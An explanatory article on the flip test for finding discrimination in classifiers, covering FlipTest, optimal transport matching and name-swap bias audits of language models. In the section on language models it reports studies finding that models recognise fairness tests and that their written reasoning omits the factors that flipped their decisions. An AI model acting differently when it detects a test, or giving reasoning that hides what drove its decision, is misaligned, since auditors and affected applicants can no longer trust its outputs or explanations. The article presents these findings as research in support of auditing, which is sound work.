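# The flip test: finding discriminatory decisions in binary classifiers with counterfactual explanations

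## The question the flip test asks

The flip test checks an automated yes-or-no decision for discrimination. For each person, an auditor asks whether the decision would have been different if that person had belonged to another group, such as the other sex or another race. If a hiring program rejects a woman but would have accepted the man who corresponds to her, the decision has flipped, and the auditor has a reason to investigate.

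The best-known version is *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020), which pairs each member of one group with a similar member of the other, applies the decision rule to both, and collects the people whose result differs from their partner's. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which man corresponds to a given woman, and researchers have done this in at least three ways.

### The rule and the auditor

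Each decision rule is a binary classifier, a function $h$ that takes a description $x$ of a person (a list of features such as income, age or years of experience) and returns 1 or 0. The person usually strongly prefers one output, but which one depends on the application. In lending, 1 tends to mean "approve", while in a policing tool it may mean "high risk". Many classifiers first compute a score and return 1 when it passes a threshold, as when a lender approves everybody above a certain credit score.

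A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. No formula determines which characteristics are protected. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take the list as given for each problem, as do most people who write on the subject. Even after the protected attribute is deleted from the inputs, other features can stand in for it. A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but correlates with the protected attribute, as hair length correlates with sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such proxies redundant encodings. Because of them, they dismiss deleting the attribute, or "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective.

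Black and colleagues envision an auditor who may have helped build the system or may be a concerned outsider. Ideally, the audit team includes someone who knows the field and the people the system will classify. Black and colleagues also assume that nobody on either side is trying to avoid a finding of discrimination, which will not be true in some audits.

FlipTest needs only black-box access to the classifier, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access would add the system's internal workings, such as the learned weights of a neural network. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a typical black-box case, in which an outside auditor submits applicant profiles to a credit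 approval system and sees only which ones it approves. Each query may cost money or count against a quota, but once the auditor has the counterpart, the comparison takes only two queries, one for the person and one for the counterpart. To construct a believable counterpart, the auditor still needs data on the population, or at least firm beliefs about it.

### What group statistics leave out

Most audits do something simpler and compare rates between groups. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, and $Y$ for the true outcome the classifier is trying to predict, for example whether a borrower repays. Demographic parity holds when equal shares of each group get the favourable decision. With 1 as the favourable output, that is

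$$\Pr(h(X)=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(h(X)=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison separately among people with the same true outcome:

$$\Pr(h(X)=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(h(X)=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

For $y=1$, the equation requires equal true positive rates, so among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets the loan. For $y=0$, it requires equal false positive rates, so among people who would default, the same share of each group gets the loan. If one group defaults more often than the other, a classifier that predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity.

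Either criterion can hold while the classifier treats people badly. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives a made-up example of a bank whose applicants belong to two races, green and purple. The bank's software lends to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. Demographic parity holds exactly, but a purple applicant with large savings can be refused at random while a green applicant with the same savings gets a loan. The software would probably violate equalized odds, since savings are presumably related to repayment.

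Group statistics can miss discrimination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly by race (black or white) and by sex, with the two independent of each other. A classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else, so it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. If the true outcome is a coin toss unrelated to either attribute, the error rates also match, and the classifier satisfies equalized odds for race and for sex. A flip test that changes each person's race but keeps their sex would reverse every decision. Half of the new decisions would be acceptances and half rejections, so the changes cancel out in the totals, which are all that group statistics record.

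Ordinary attempts at fairness can unintentionally produce milder versions of that classifier. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) constructed a hiring data set in which past employers had considered only work experience, and women had less of it on average. They then considered a learning method that must bring the hiring rates of men and women close together but cannot use sex when making decisions. The resulting rule gives weight to hair length, which is irrelevant to the job. The hiring rates come out nearly equal, but the rule rejects some short-haired women whom the experience-only rule would have hired, and hires some long-haired men whom it would have rejected. Black and colleagues use the same data as their running example because an audit of hiring rates would find almost nothing wrong.

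Group statistics also do not show how a disparity comes about. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own criterion. They call a test oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the group and the prediction, and they prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that people might well judge differently. Such a test does not use the features $X$, so it cannot show whether a classifier relies on work experience or on hair.

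This gap is a practical problem for people who have to act on an audit. Barach (2026) points out in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that a candidate contests one rejection, and that a reviewer with tens of thousands of decisions and a failing group ratio doesn't know which files to open first. That paper dates from August 2026, more than six years after FlipTest, and comparing group rates is still the normal way to audit.

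There is good reason to use group statistics because, as Kearns and colleagues note, an auditor can check them without assuming anything about the underlying population, whereas guarantees for individuals seem to require further assumptions. The flip test also needs assumptions, which it uses to construct each person's counterpart.

### Three ways to build the counterpart

Suppose a woman with long hair and five years of experience applies for a job. What would she look like as a man?

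In the attribute-only flip, an auditor changes the entry for sex and nothing else. Galhotra and colleagues test software this way. In their loan example, two applicants have the same name, age, income, savings, employment status and requested amount, but different races. If only one gets the loan, race affected the decision. This test is quick and leaves no doubt about what caused the change, but it finds nothing when a classifier relies on proxies and never uses the protected attribute itself.

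Matching replaces the edited record with a similar member of the other group. Black and colleagues reason that a difference in treatment is weak evidence of discrimination unless the two people are so similar that nothing else justifies it. If an employer hires a man with 20 years of relevant experience over a woman with none, few people would attribute the decision to sex. The flip test therefore uses the pairing with the lowest total difference across all pairs, which is called an optimal transport map. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit decisions, instead matches people to their nearest neighbours in features that reflect merit.

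The remaining approach simulates the counterpart with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Kusner and colleagues estimate a person's background factors from what can be observed about them, change the protected attribute, and recompute everything that follows from it. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The simulated counterpart of a driver from that race is exactly as aggressive as the original but may own a car of another colour. If the insurer's prediction differs for the counterpart, it fails counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same when the causal model changes the protected attribute and all its consequences.

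The attribute-only flip turns the applicant into a man with long hair and five years of experience, who may be unusual among the male applicants. Matching would probably pair her with a man who has shorter hair and more experience, because the men in this pool differ from the women in those ways. The causal model's counterpart depends on the modeller's assumptions. If the equations include career breaks that women take and men do not, her male counterpart has those years added to his experience. The same classifier could easily accept two of these men and reject the third, so a reported flip means little unless the auditor says which counterpart produced it.

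Barach uses a hybrid method, which sets the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, leaves the features that count as merit unchanged, and scores the candidate again. The method flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It doesn't need a similarity measure or a causal model, but someone must still sort the features into proxies and merit, and the method misses the effect of any proxy that nobody listed.

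### Two counterfactual questions

All of these are counterfactual tests because they compare what happened with what would have happened under a different condition. They are easy to confuse with "counterfactual explanations", a term that usually refers to something else.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about the input for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally, the explanation describes the closest possible world in which the decision is different, meaning the one that requires the smallest change to the input. It doesn't require explaining the classifier's inner logic, and black-box access can suffice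 here as well.

Wachter and colleagues mark the difference from Kusner's work themselves. Kusner's group changes the person's race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same. Wachter's group requires the decision to change and looks for an input that changes it. In symbols, a flip test fixes one alternative input, the counterpart $c(x)$, and checks whether

$$h(c(x)) \neq h(x).$$

An explanation in the usual sense leaves the alternative open and searches for it:

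$$\text{find the } x' \text{ closest to } x \text{ such that } h(x') \neq h(x).$$

This makes the flip test a special case of the search for counterfactual explanations, in which the auditor permits only one alternative, $c(x)$. When the decision flips, $c(x)$ is a counterfactual explanation ("you were rejected; had you been this man, you would have been hired"), though others may be much closer to $x$. When the decision does not flip, the flip test stops with a negative result, whereas the open search continues until it finds a change that flips the decision, if one exists.

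An auditor cannot treat the flip test and a closest-counterfactual explanation as interchangeable. Consider an invented lender that takes each applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 10 if the applicant belongs to group 1, and approves anyone left with at least 40. An applicant from group 1 who earns £45,000 scores 35 and is refused. Changing the applicant's group would lead to approval, as would another £5,000 of income. If the measure of closeness counts £5,000 as a smaller change than a change of group, the explanation will mention only income, and the applicant will think that income was the problem. Wachter and colleagues warn that, with the distance measures they use, an explanation that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

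The two questions also serve different people. Most methods for generating counterfactual explanations aim at recourse, meaning the changes a rejected person could make to obtain the favourable decision. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* separates these methods from fairness auditing for that reason. A rejected woman can't act on the finding that a man would have got the job, but that finding is what matters most to an auditor.

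Some researchers avoid imagining a change of group. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) describe "what would have happened had your race been different?" as the traditional starting point in this field. They explore holding the protected characteristic fixed instead and asking which different starting conditions would explain a different outcome for the person as they are. This shifts the inquiry from the person's race to their circumstances, and it gives up the comparison that the flip test relies on.

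Wachter and colleagues doubt that explanations of single decisions are the right tool for uncovering systematic bias, and expect more from large-scale statistical analysis. FlipTest partly addresses this concern, because Black and colleagues apply the test to every member of a group, then count the flips in each direction and look at who is affected.

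## Changing only the protected attribute

The attribute-only flip takes the flip test's question literally. Write the decision as $h(x,a)$, where $a$ is the protected attribute and $x$ is the rest of the person's description. The flip rate is the share of the $n$ people in the test whose decision differs when the auditor replaces $a$ with another value $a'$:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : h(x_i,a_i') \neq h(x_i,a_i)\,\}.$$

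Social scientists first tried a version of this test on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs and found that otherwise identical CVs got more callbacks under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. An employer who received the same CV under two names would become suspicious, so such experiments compare averages over many applications. With software, an auditor can run one application twice and see both decisions for the same person.

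### Automated search

Most programs accept far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Galhotra and colleagues wrote a tool called Themis that estimates the flip rate from random samples. The user supplies the program, the values each feature can take, a confidence level and an acceptable error. Themis then proceeds as follows:

1. It generates a random input and runs the program on it.
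2. It tries the other combinations of values for the protected attributes, with every other feature fixed, until the output changes or no combinations remain.
3. It updates $p$, the proportion of inputs so far for which the output changed.
4. It stops once the margin of error, $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$, is small enough. Here $r$ is the number of inputs so far and $z$ depends on the confidence level. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

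Galhotra and colleagues call the result the causal discrimination score and prove that it is never smaller than the gap in acceptance rates over the same inputs. Suppose a program accepts 65% of purple profiles and 23% of green ones. The two sets of profiles are identical apart from race, so at least 42% of profiles must get a different decision when race changes.

The score can also be much larger than the gap. Galhotra and colleagues tested twenty classifiers that predicted either income from US census records or creditworthiness from German bank records. Twelve of them used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of these was a decision tree whose training penalised discrimination by gender. Its rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing gender changed the output for 11.27% of inputs, and changing race changed it for 38.40%. In another classifier,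 which used no fairness method, changing race alone changed the output for 0.05% of inputs, but letting country of origin change too raised this to 98.1%. Some of that increase comes from how the score is calculated, because two attributes give Themis many more combinations to try in step 2, and an input counts if any one of them flips the output.

Because adding an attribute can only raise the score, Themis can skip any combination of attributes that includes a set whose score already exceeds the user's threshold. This cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average.

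Testing random inputs is still a slow way to find flips. For example, a classifier might add up points, accept anyone with at least $t$, and give members of one group $b$ extra points. Changing a person's group then changes the decision only if their other features earn them at least $t-b$ points but fewer than $t$. If $b$ is small, few random inputs fall in that range.

Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, search for such regions deliberately. They start from real records in the training data, taking them in turn from four clusters so that the starting points vary. For each record, they change the protected attribute and check for a flip. They then use LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, to build a small decision tree. The record's path through the tree is a list of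 conditions, such as "savings below this amount and loan longer than that". They reverse one condition and use a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the new list. After a flip, they reverse a condition that seems to matter little and keep the rest, to stay nearby and find more flips. If there was no flip, they reverse a condition that matters a lot, to search elsewhere.

Across twelve combinations of data set and protected attribute, an average of 30.3% of the inputs from this method produced a flip, compared with 6.4% for Themis. For sex in the census data, this method found 462 flips in 1,000 inputs, and Themis found one in 990. On one set of fraud records, this method found none in 656 attempts, while Themis found three in 999. All the classifiers were logistic regressions, which work like the points system above, so the comparison is weak evidence about more complicated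 models.

The search is good at producing examples for a developer, but it concentrates on places where flips are common, so the figure of 462 in 1,000 is useless for estimating how many people would get a different decision if their sex changed. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) replaces the constraint solver, which is slow on complex neural networks, with a genetic algorithm, and extends the search to text. None of these searches can show that a classifier has no flips, although an exact logical check can for some classifiers.

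### Proxies

Suppose a lender accepts everyone who lives in the north district and rejects everyone else. In group A, 80 out of 100 people live there, and in group B, 20 out of 100 do. The classifier does not take group as an input, so $h(x,a)=h(x,a')$ for all 200 people and the flip rate is zero, even though the lender accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

The proof that the flip rate is at least as large as the gap in acceptance rates doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both groups contain the same profiles. The inputs Themis generates satisfy that assumption. If half of all generated addresses are in the north, the rule accepts half of each group and Themis reports no discrimination of either kind. The 60-point gap appears only among real people, because the two groups live in different places.

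Galhotra and colleagues give a real example of this problem. In 2016, Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every neighbourhood around them, even though race was not an input. They propose measuring group rates again on a realistic population. This group statistic would expose the district rule, but both that rule and the hiring rule that relies on hair length pass the attribute-only flip on any population.

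An auditor could change the district along with the group, but would then have to decide which people move. If everyone in group A moved to the south, the result would not match the real group B, which has 20 people in the north.

### Unrealistic inputs

Even when the classifier uses the protected attribute, changing it alone can produce a person unlike anyone in the data. For example, the census records that Galhotra and colleagues used have a separate column for family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. Changing only the sex in a married man's record produces a woman listed as a husband. Some critics deny that race or sex can change alone even in principle.

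When an input is unlike a classifier's training examples, the output depends largely on how the learning method happened to extrapolate, and a flip in that output may never affect a real applicant. Black and colleagues therefore want to test the classifier only on inputs that resemble its training data. Galhotra and colleagues accept that changing one feature alone can create unrepresentative inputs, but warn that testing only realistic inputs may hide discrimination.

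Whether to count a flip that depends on an unrealistic input depends on the purpose of the audit. For a developer who wants to know whether race enters a calculation anywhere, every flip is useful evidence. Someone estimating how many applicants the program harms needs both the original and the altered applicant in each comparison to be realistic, and running the test on real applicants guarantees this only for the original.

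### Names and pronouns in text

Auditors now use the attribute-only flip mostly on language models. They take a prompt that describes a person and asks for a yes-or-no decision, then change the person's name, pronouns or stated group.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) established this approach at the AI company Anthropic in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to write 70 decision questions, such as whether to grant a work visa, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They discarded draft questions about children because filling in the ages would have produced contradictions, such as a 90-year-old child. Combining the 70 questions with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. A second version conveyed race and gender through names.

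Their method can detect differences in how the model treats people even when its decision does not flip. It converts the probability $p$ that the model answers "yes" to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and compares the result with that for a 60-year-old white man. A difference of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0, the model they tested, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the prompt conveyed race and gender only through names. Adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

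Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias stop working in more realistic prompts. They asked models whether to interview candidates, using real CVs with altered names, and included an anti-bias instruction in every prompt. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no difference between groups. When the prompts also gave a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The race gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference.

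Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered directly about a job at Meta. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason before answering, then returned with the top-10% instruction. However, that last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have reported a race gap or none, depending on the prompt.

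Karvonen and Marks also read the reasoning behind individual flips. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed for 63 CVs, and neither race nor gender appeared as a factor in its written reasoning.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such unmentioned influences. A language model reads some applications and proposes features that might matter, then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. The procedure reports a feature if it shifts decisions in a consistent direction and is cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the flipped pairs. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

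In one loan application, a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Effects in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 points. Across six of the models, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The procedure also found effects nobody had specified beforehand, such as a preference for formal writing. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to others to decide which shifts are unfair.

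*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by David Rozado that also found a preference for female candidates, in nearly all of 22 models and across 70 professions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of bias had changed over time. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and by 2026 there was no detectable gap. They suggest that companies' training against bias first overcorrected and then improved.

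Other recent audits also find little evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points against Black candidates to 0.2 points in their favour. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Their evidence on opioid prescriptions is less precise, and one of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 points. The choice of model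 mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

It is too early to conclude that the problem has gone away. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts that asked for only a number, and Karvonen and Marks found almost no differences with short prompts in 2025. Realistic material may still reveal differences. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) includes 300 criminal justice cases based on real charges and prior records, and GPT-5.2's decisions flipped more often on these than on invented scenarios. Newer models seem more even-handed in simple tests, but such tests are weak evidence about a hiring system whose prompt runs to several pages.

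Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias. They gave that description for none of the requests with a single application, so recognition is less likely to explain the small gap in yes-or-no decisions. Comparing models is even harder. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten models, and the resulting rankings of the models by bias mostly disagreed.

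### What a name carries

A first name can signal more than race and sex. It can suggest a person's age, because names go in and out of fashion, and many names are more common in some regions or social classes than in others. If a model rejects Tyrone and accepts Greg, it may be responding to the class it associates with each name. That would hardly excuse the decision, but the auditor could not safely attribute it to race.

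Using many names only partly solves this problem. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40, and leaving out any one of them barely changed their estimates, so no single name drove the results. But if most names for one group also suggest a lower income, averaging over them preserves that difference. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from social class.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured how much a model's answers depend on the way a prompt signals the user's race. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice, and signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. For each prompt, they recorded how far adding the signal shifted the model's answer. When the kind of signal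 was the same, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. When the group was the same but the kind of signal differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers than White users with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

Stating the group outright avoids the extra associations of a name. But Young and Matthews point out that companies train models to be careful about explicit mentions of race and sex, so the model may behave differently when it has to infer them. An auditor can also keep the name and change only the stated sex. In one of its tests, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, to Keisha, a 59-year-old man. The name and the sex then don't match, which again makes the input unrealistic. The audit leaves out swaps that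 make no medical sense, such as those involving pregnancy.

A CV can also signal race without a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous CVs. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. A college also signals prestige and location, so the researchers tested whether race explained the preference. In the open models, they found a direction in the internal activity that distinguished Black from White people in a separate set of prompts, and neutralised it. Most of the college effect disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from race. An auditor with only black-box access could not have run this test.

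Mistakes in assigning names can also look like discrimination. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, the Black names had ended up on weaker applications, which made a rewording of the instructions seem to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

### Random variation

Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Instability Floors*. They ran a medical decision system ten times on each of 16 invented patients, with no changes to the input, and compared the runs in pairs. Decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about controlled drugs.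 Average rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An audit that reported a flip rate of 8% for such a system might have measured only random variation.

Subtracting the random flips from the total doesn't work well, for a reason that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive. Let $p$ be the probability of "yes" for the original prompt and $q$ the probability after the change of group. If the auditor runs each version once, the two answers differ with probability

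$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the average rate at which repeated decisions on the same version differ. The effect of group adds only the square of the shift in probability. If a change of group raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 60% for each of 1,000 applicants, which is a large effect, random variation alone would produce about 490 flips. The effect of group would bring the expected total to 500, an increase too small to notice.

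The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the same example, about 300 applicants go from "no" to "yes" and 200 from "yes" to "no". If group had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. With many applicants, it needs only one run of each version. It can still miss a model that favours a group in some cases and penalises it in others, because the flips cancel out, as opposing effects do in group statistics.

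This also affects how to read the finding that models don't mention a person's group in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer per version, so some of their pairs probably flipped by chance. In those pairs, race or sex had no influence for the reasoning to mention. The overall shift in decisions is still solid evidence of an effect, but the lack of any mention in a single pair is weaker evidence that the model concealed one.

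Auditors can reduce the randomness in most models by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines gave the same answer each time, but a model they reached over the internet still varied. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement in their main system. Tamkin and colleagues avoided most of the problem by reading the probability of "yes" directly, though not every company lets outsiders see it.

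A rejected applicant who wants to know whether race changed their own result needs more than one run of each version. If the true probabilities are 50% and 60%, the auditor must run each version about 200 times for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

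## Matching people across groups by optimal transport

FlipTest replaces a person's whole record with one from the other group, which avoids the missed proxies and unrealistic inputs that come from flipping only the protected attribute. The lender in the earlier example accepts only people from the north district, where 80 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B live. If each person in A must have a different counterpart in B, at most 20 of A's northerners can have counterparts in the north, so at least 60 must have counterparts in the south. The lender accepts these northerners and rejects their counterparts. If the records contain other features, those features determine which northerners are matched with southerners.

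### The lowest-cost pairing

The mathematics goes back to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 studied how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In FlipTest, the two piles are two groups of people. Let $S=\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ be the women in a sample and $S'$ an equal number of men. A cost function $c(x,x')$ measures how different two people are. An optimal transport map is the one-to-one pairing $f$ from $S$ to $S'$ that minimises the average cost

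$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i, f(x_i)).$$

Minimising the cost keeps the pairs similar, and the one-to-one rule keeps the counterparts realistic because they are exactly the men in the sample. Black and colleagues want both properties because a flip between dissimilar or unrealistic people is weak evidence of discrimination.

The rule also distinguishes optimal transport from nearest-neighbour matching, in which several women can share a counterpart. If the men have more experience on average, nearest-neighbour matching can leave out the most experienced men. Optimal transport has to include them, so some women get counterparts considerably different from themselves. The pairing is based only on similarity and does not establish what any woman would have been like as a man.

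### Eight applicants

Suppose four women score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a hiring test, and four men score 50, 60, 70 and 80. An auditor could pair women with men by rank, from lowest to highest, or first pair those with equal scores and then pair the remaining woman and man.

| Woman's score | Counterpart by rank | Counterpart with equals first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
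| 70 | 80 | 70 |
| **Total squared difference** | 400 | 1,600 |
| **Total absolute difference** | 40 | 40 |

With squared differences, no pairing costs less than 400. For any woman with score $x$ and man with score $y$,

$$(y-x)^2 \geq 20(y-x)-100,$$

because the left side minus the right side is $(y-x-10)^2$. The men's scores add up to 260 and the women's to 220, so the differences $y-x$ add up to 40 in every pairing. Adding the inequality over four pairs gives a total cost of at least $20\times 40-4\times 100=400$. A pairing reaches that minimum only if every man scores exactly 10 more than his partner, which makes the pairing by rank the only optimal one.

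More generally, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), a textbook, proves that pairing by rank is the unique optimum for a single feature when people's values are distinct and the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference. Strict convexity means that each extra point of difference adds more to the cost than the last. If the higher-scoring of two women is paired with the lower-scoring of two men, swapping the men always reduces the total cost. With squared differences, the total falls by $2(x'-x)(y'-y)$, where $x<x'$ are the women's scores and $y<y'$ the men's.

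Minimizing the total absolute difference does not single out one pairing, because 8 of the 24 possible pairings tie at 40. These are the pairings in which no woman has a lower-scoring man as her counterpart. The textbook calls this "book-shifting", because you can move a row of books along by shifting every book one place or by carrying the first book to the far end. A cost that grows more and more slowly with distance instead favors pairing equals first over pairing by rank. With the square root of the difference, the total is about 6.3 for pairing equals first and about 12.6 for pairing by rank.

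The cost function determines whether three of the women are matched with men who have identical scores or all four are matched with men who scored 10 points higher. The flip test can flag different women under the two pairings, and an auditor can't tell from the data which comparison is fairer. The auditor might prefer to compare people with equal scores if the scores measure ability well, but comparing people of the same rank within their groups makes more sense if the scored test itself puts women at a disadvantage.

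### What counts as similar

Most records have more than one feature, and the cost function must combine them. Black and colleagues use the square of the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all the features:

$$c(x,x')=\Big(\sum_j |x_j-x'_j|\Big)^2.$$

They chose this cost function because it gave reliable results in their experiments, and their method works with any other that suits the setting. They admit that it is hard to decide which people count as similar for the purpose of establishing discrimination.

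With one feature, this cost is the squared difference, so minimising it pairs people by rank. With several features, ties can return. Suppose an employer records experience and a test result, both in standardised units. Ann has (0, 1) and Beth has (1, 0), while Carl has (1, 2) and Dan has (3, 1). Pairing Ann with Carl and Beth with Dan costs $2^2+3^2=13$, and pairing Ann with Dan and Beth with Carl also costs $3^2+2^2=13$. Under the squared straight-line distance, which adds up the squared differences, the first pairing would cost 7 and the second 13. Ties under the L1 cost are most likely when features are whole numbers, such as counts of arrests, because many people have equal totals.

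Costs of this kind are also harder to handle mathematically. *A strategy for non-strictly convex transport costs* (2009) proves that an optimal map exists for a class of costs that includes the squared L1 distance, when there are two features and the first group has a continuous distribution. For the squared straight-line distance, an optimal map exists and is unique under similar conditions. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) uses that distance in its extension of FlipTest.

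The distance between two people also depends on the units used for each feature. Suppose a woman has 5 years of experience and earns £30,000. One man has 5 years and earns £32,000, and another has 15 years and earns £30,100. With income in pounds, her L1 distance is 2,000 to the first man and 110 to the second, so the man with three times her experience counts as much more similar. With income in thousands of pounds, the distances are 2 and 10.1, so the first man is closer.

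A common remedy is to rescale every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, as Black and colleagues did for their policing and hiring data. This makes the result independent of the units, but in the hiring data it also makes a typical difference in hair length count as much as a typical difference in work experience. They left the law school data unscaled to match the earlier analysis by Kusner and colleagues. A one-point difference on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, then counted as much as a one-point difference in grade average, which has a maximum of 4.

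An auditor can also weight the features deliberately. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* describes the extreme case for squared differences and continuous data. As the weight on experience becomes far larger than the weight on hair length, the map approaches one that pairs people by their rank in experience and uses hair length only to choose among people with the same experience.

### Computing an exact map

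Trying every pairing is impractical, since 20 women and 20 men can be paired in about 2.4 quintillion ways. For a single feature, it is enough to sort both groups by that feature and pair them in order. For several features, Black and colleagues mention two standard approaches, the Hungarian method and linear programming.

The Hungarian method uses the same kind of argument as the proof for the eight applicants. It assigns a number $f_i$ to each woman $i$ and a number $g_j$ to each man $j$ so that $f_i+g_j$ never exceeds the cost of pairing them. The sum of all these numbers is then a lower bound on the total cost of any complete pairing. In the example, the numbers are $-20x$ for a woman with score $x$ and $20y-100$ for a man with score $y$, and they add up to 400. The method adjusts the numbers and adds one pair at a time, using only pairs whose cost equals $f_i+g_j$. Once everyone has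 a partner, the total cost equals the lower bound, so the pairing is optimal.

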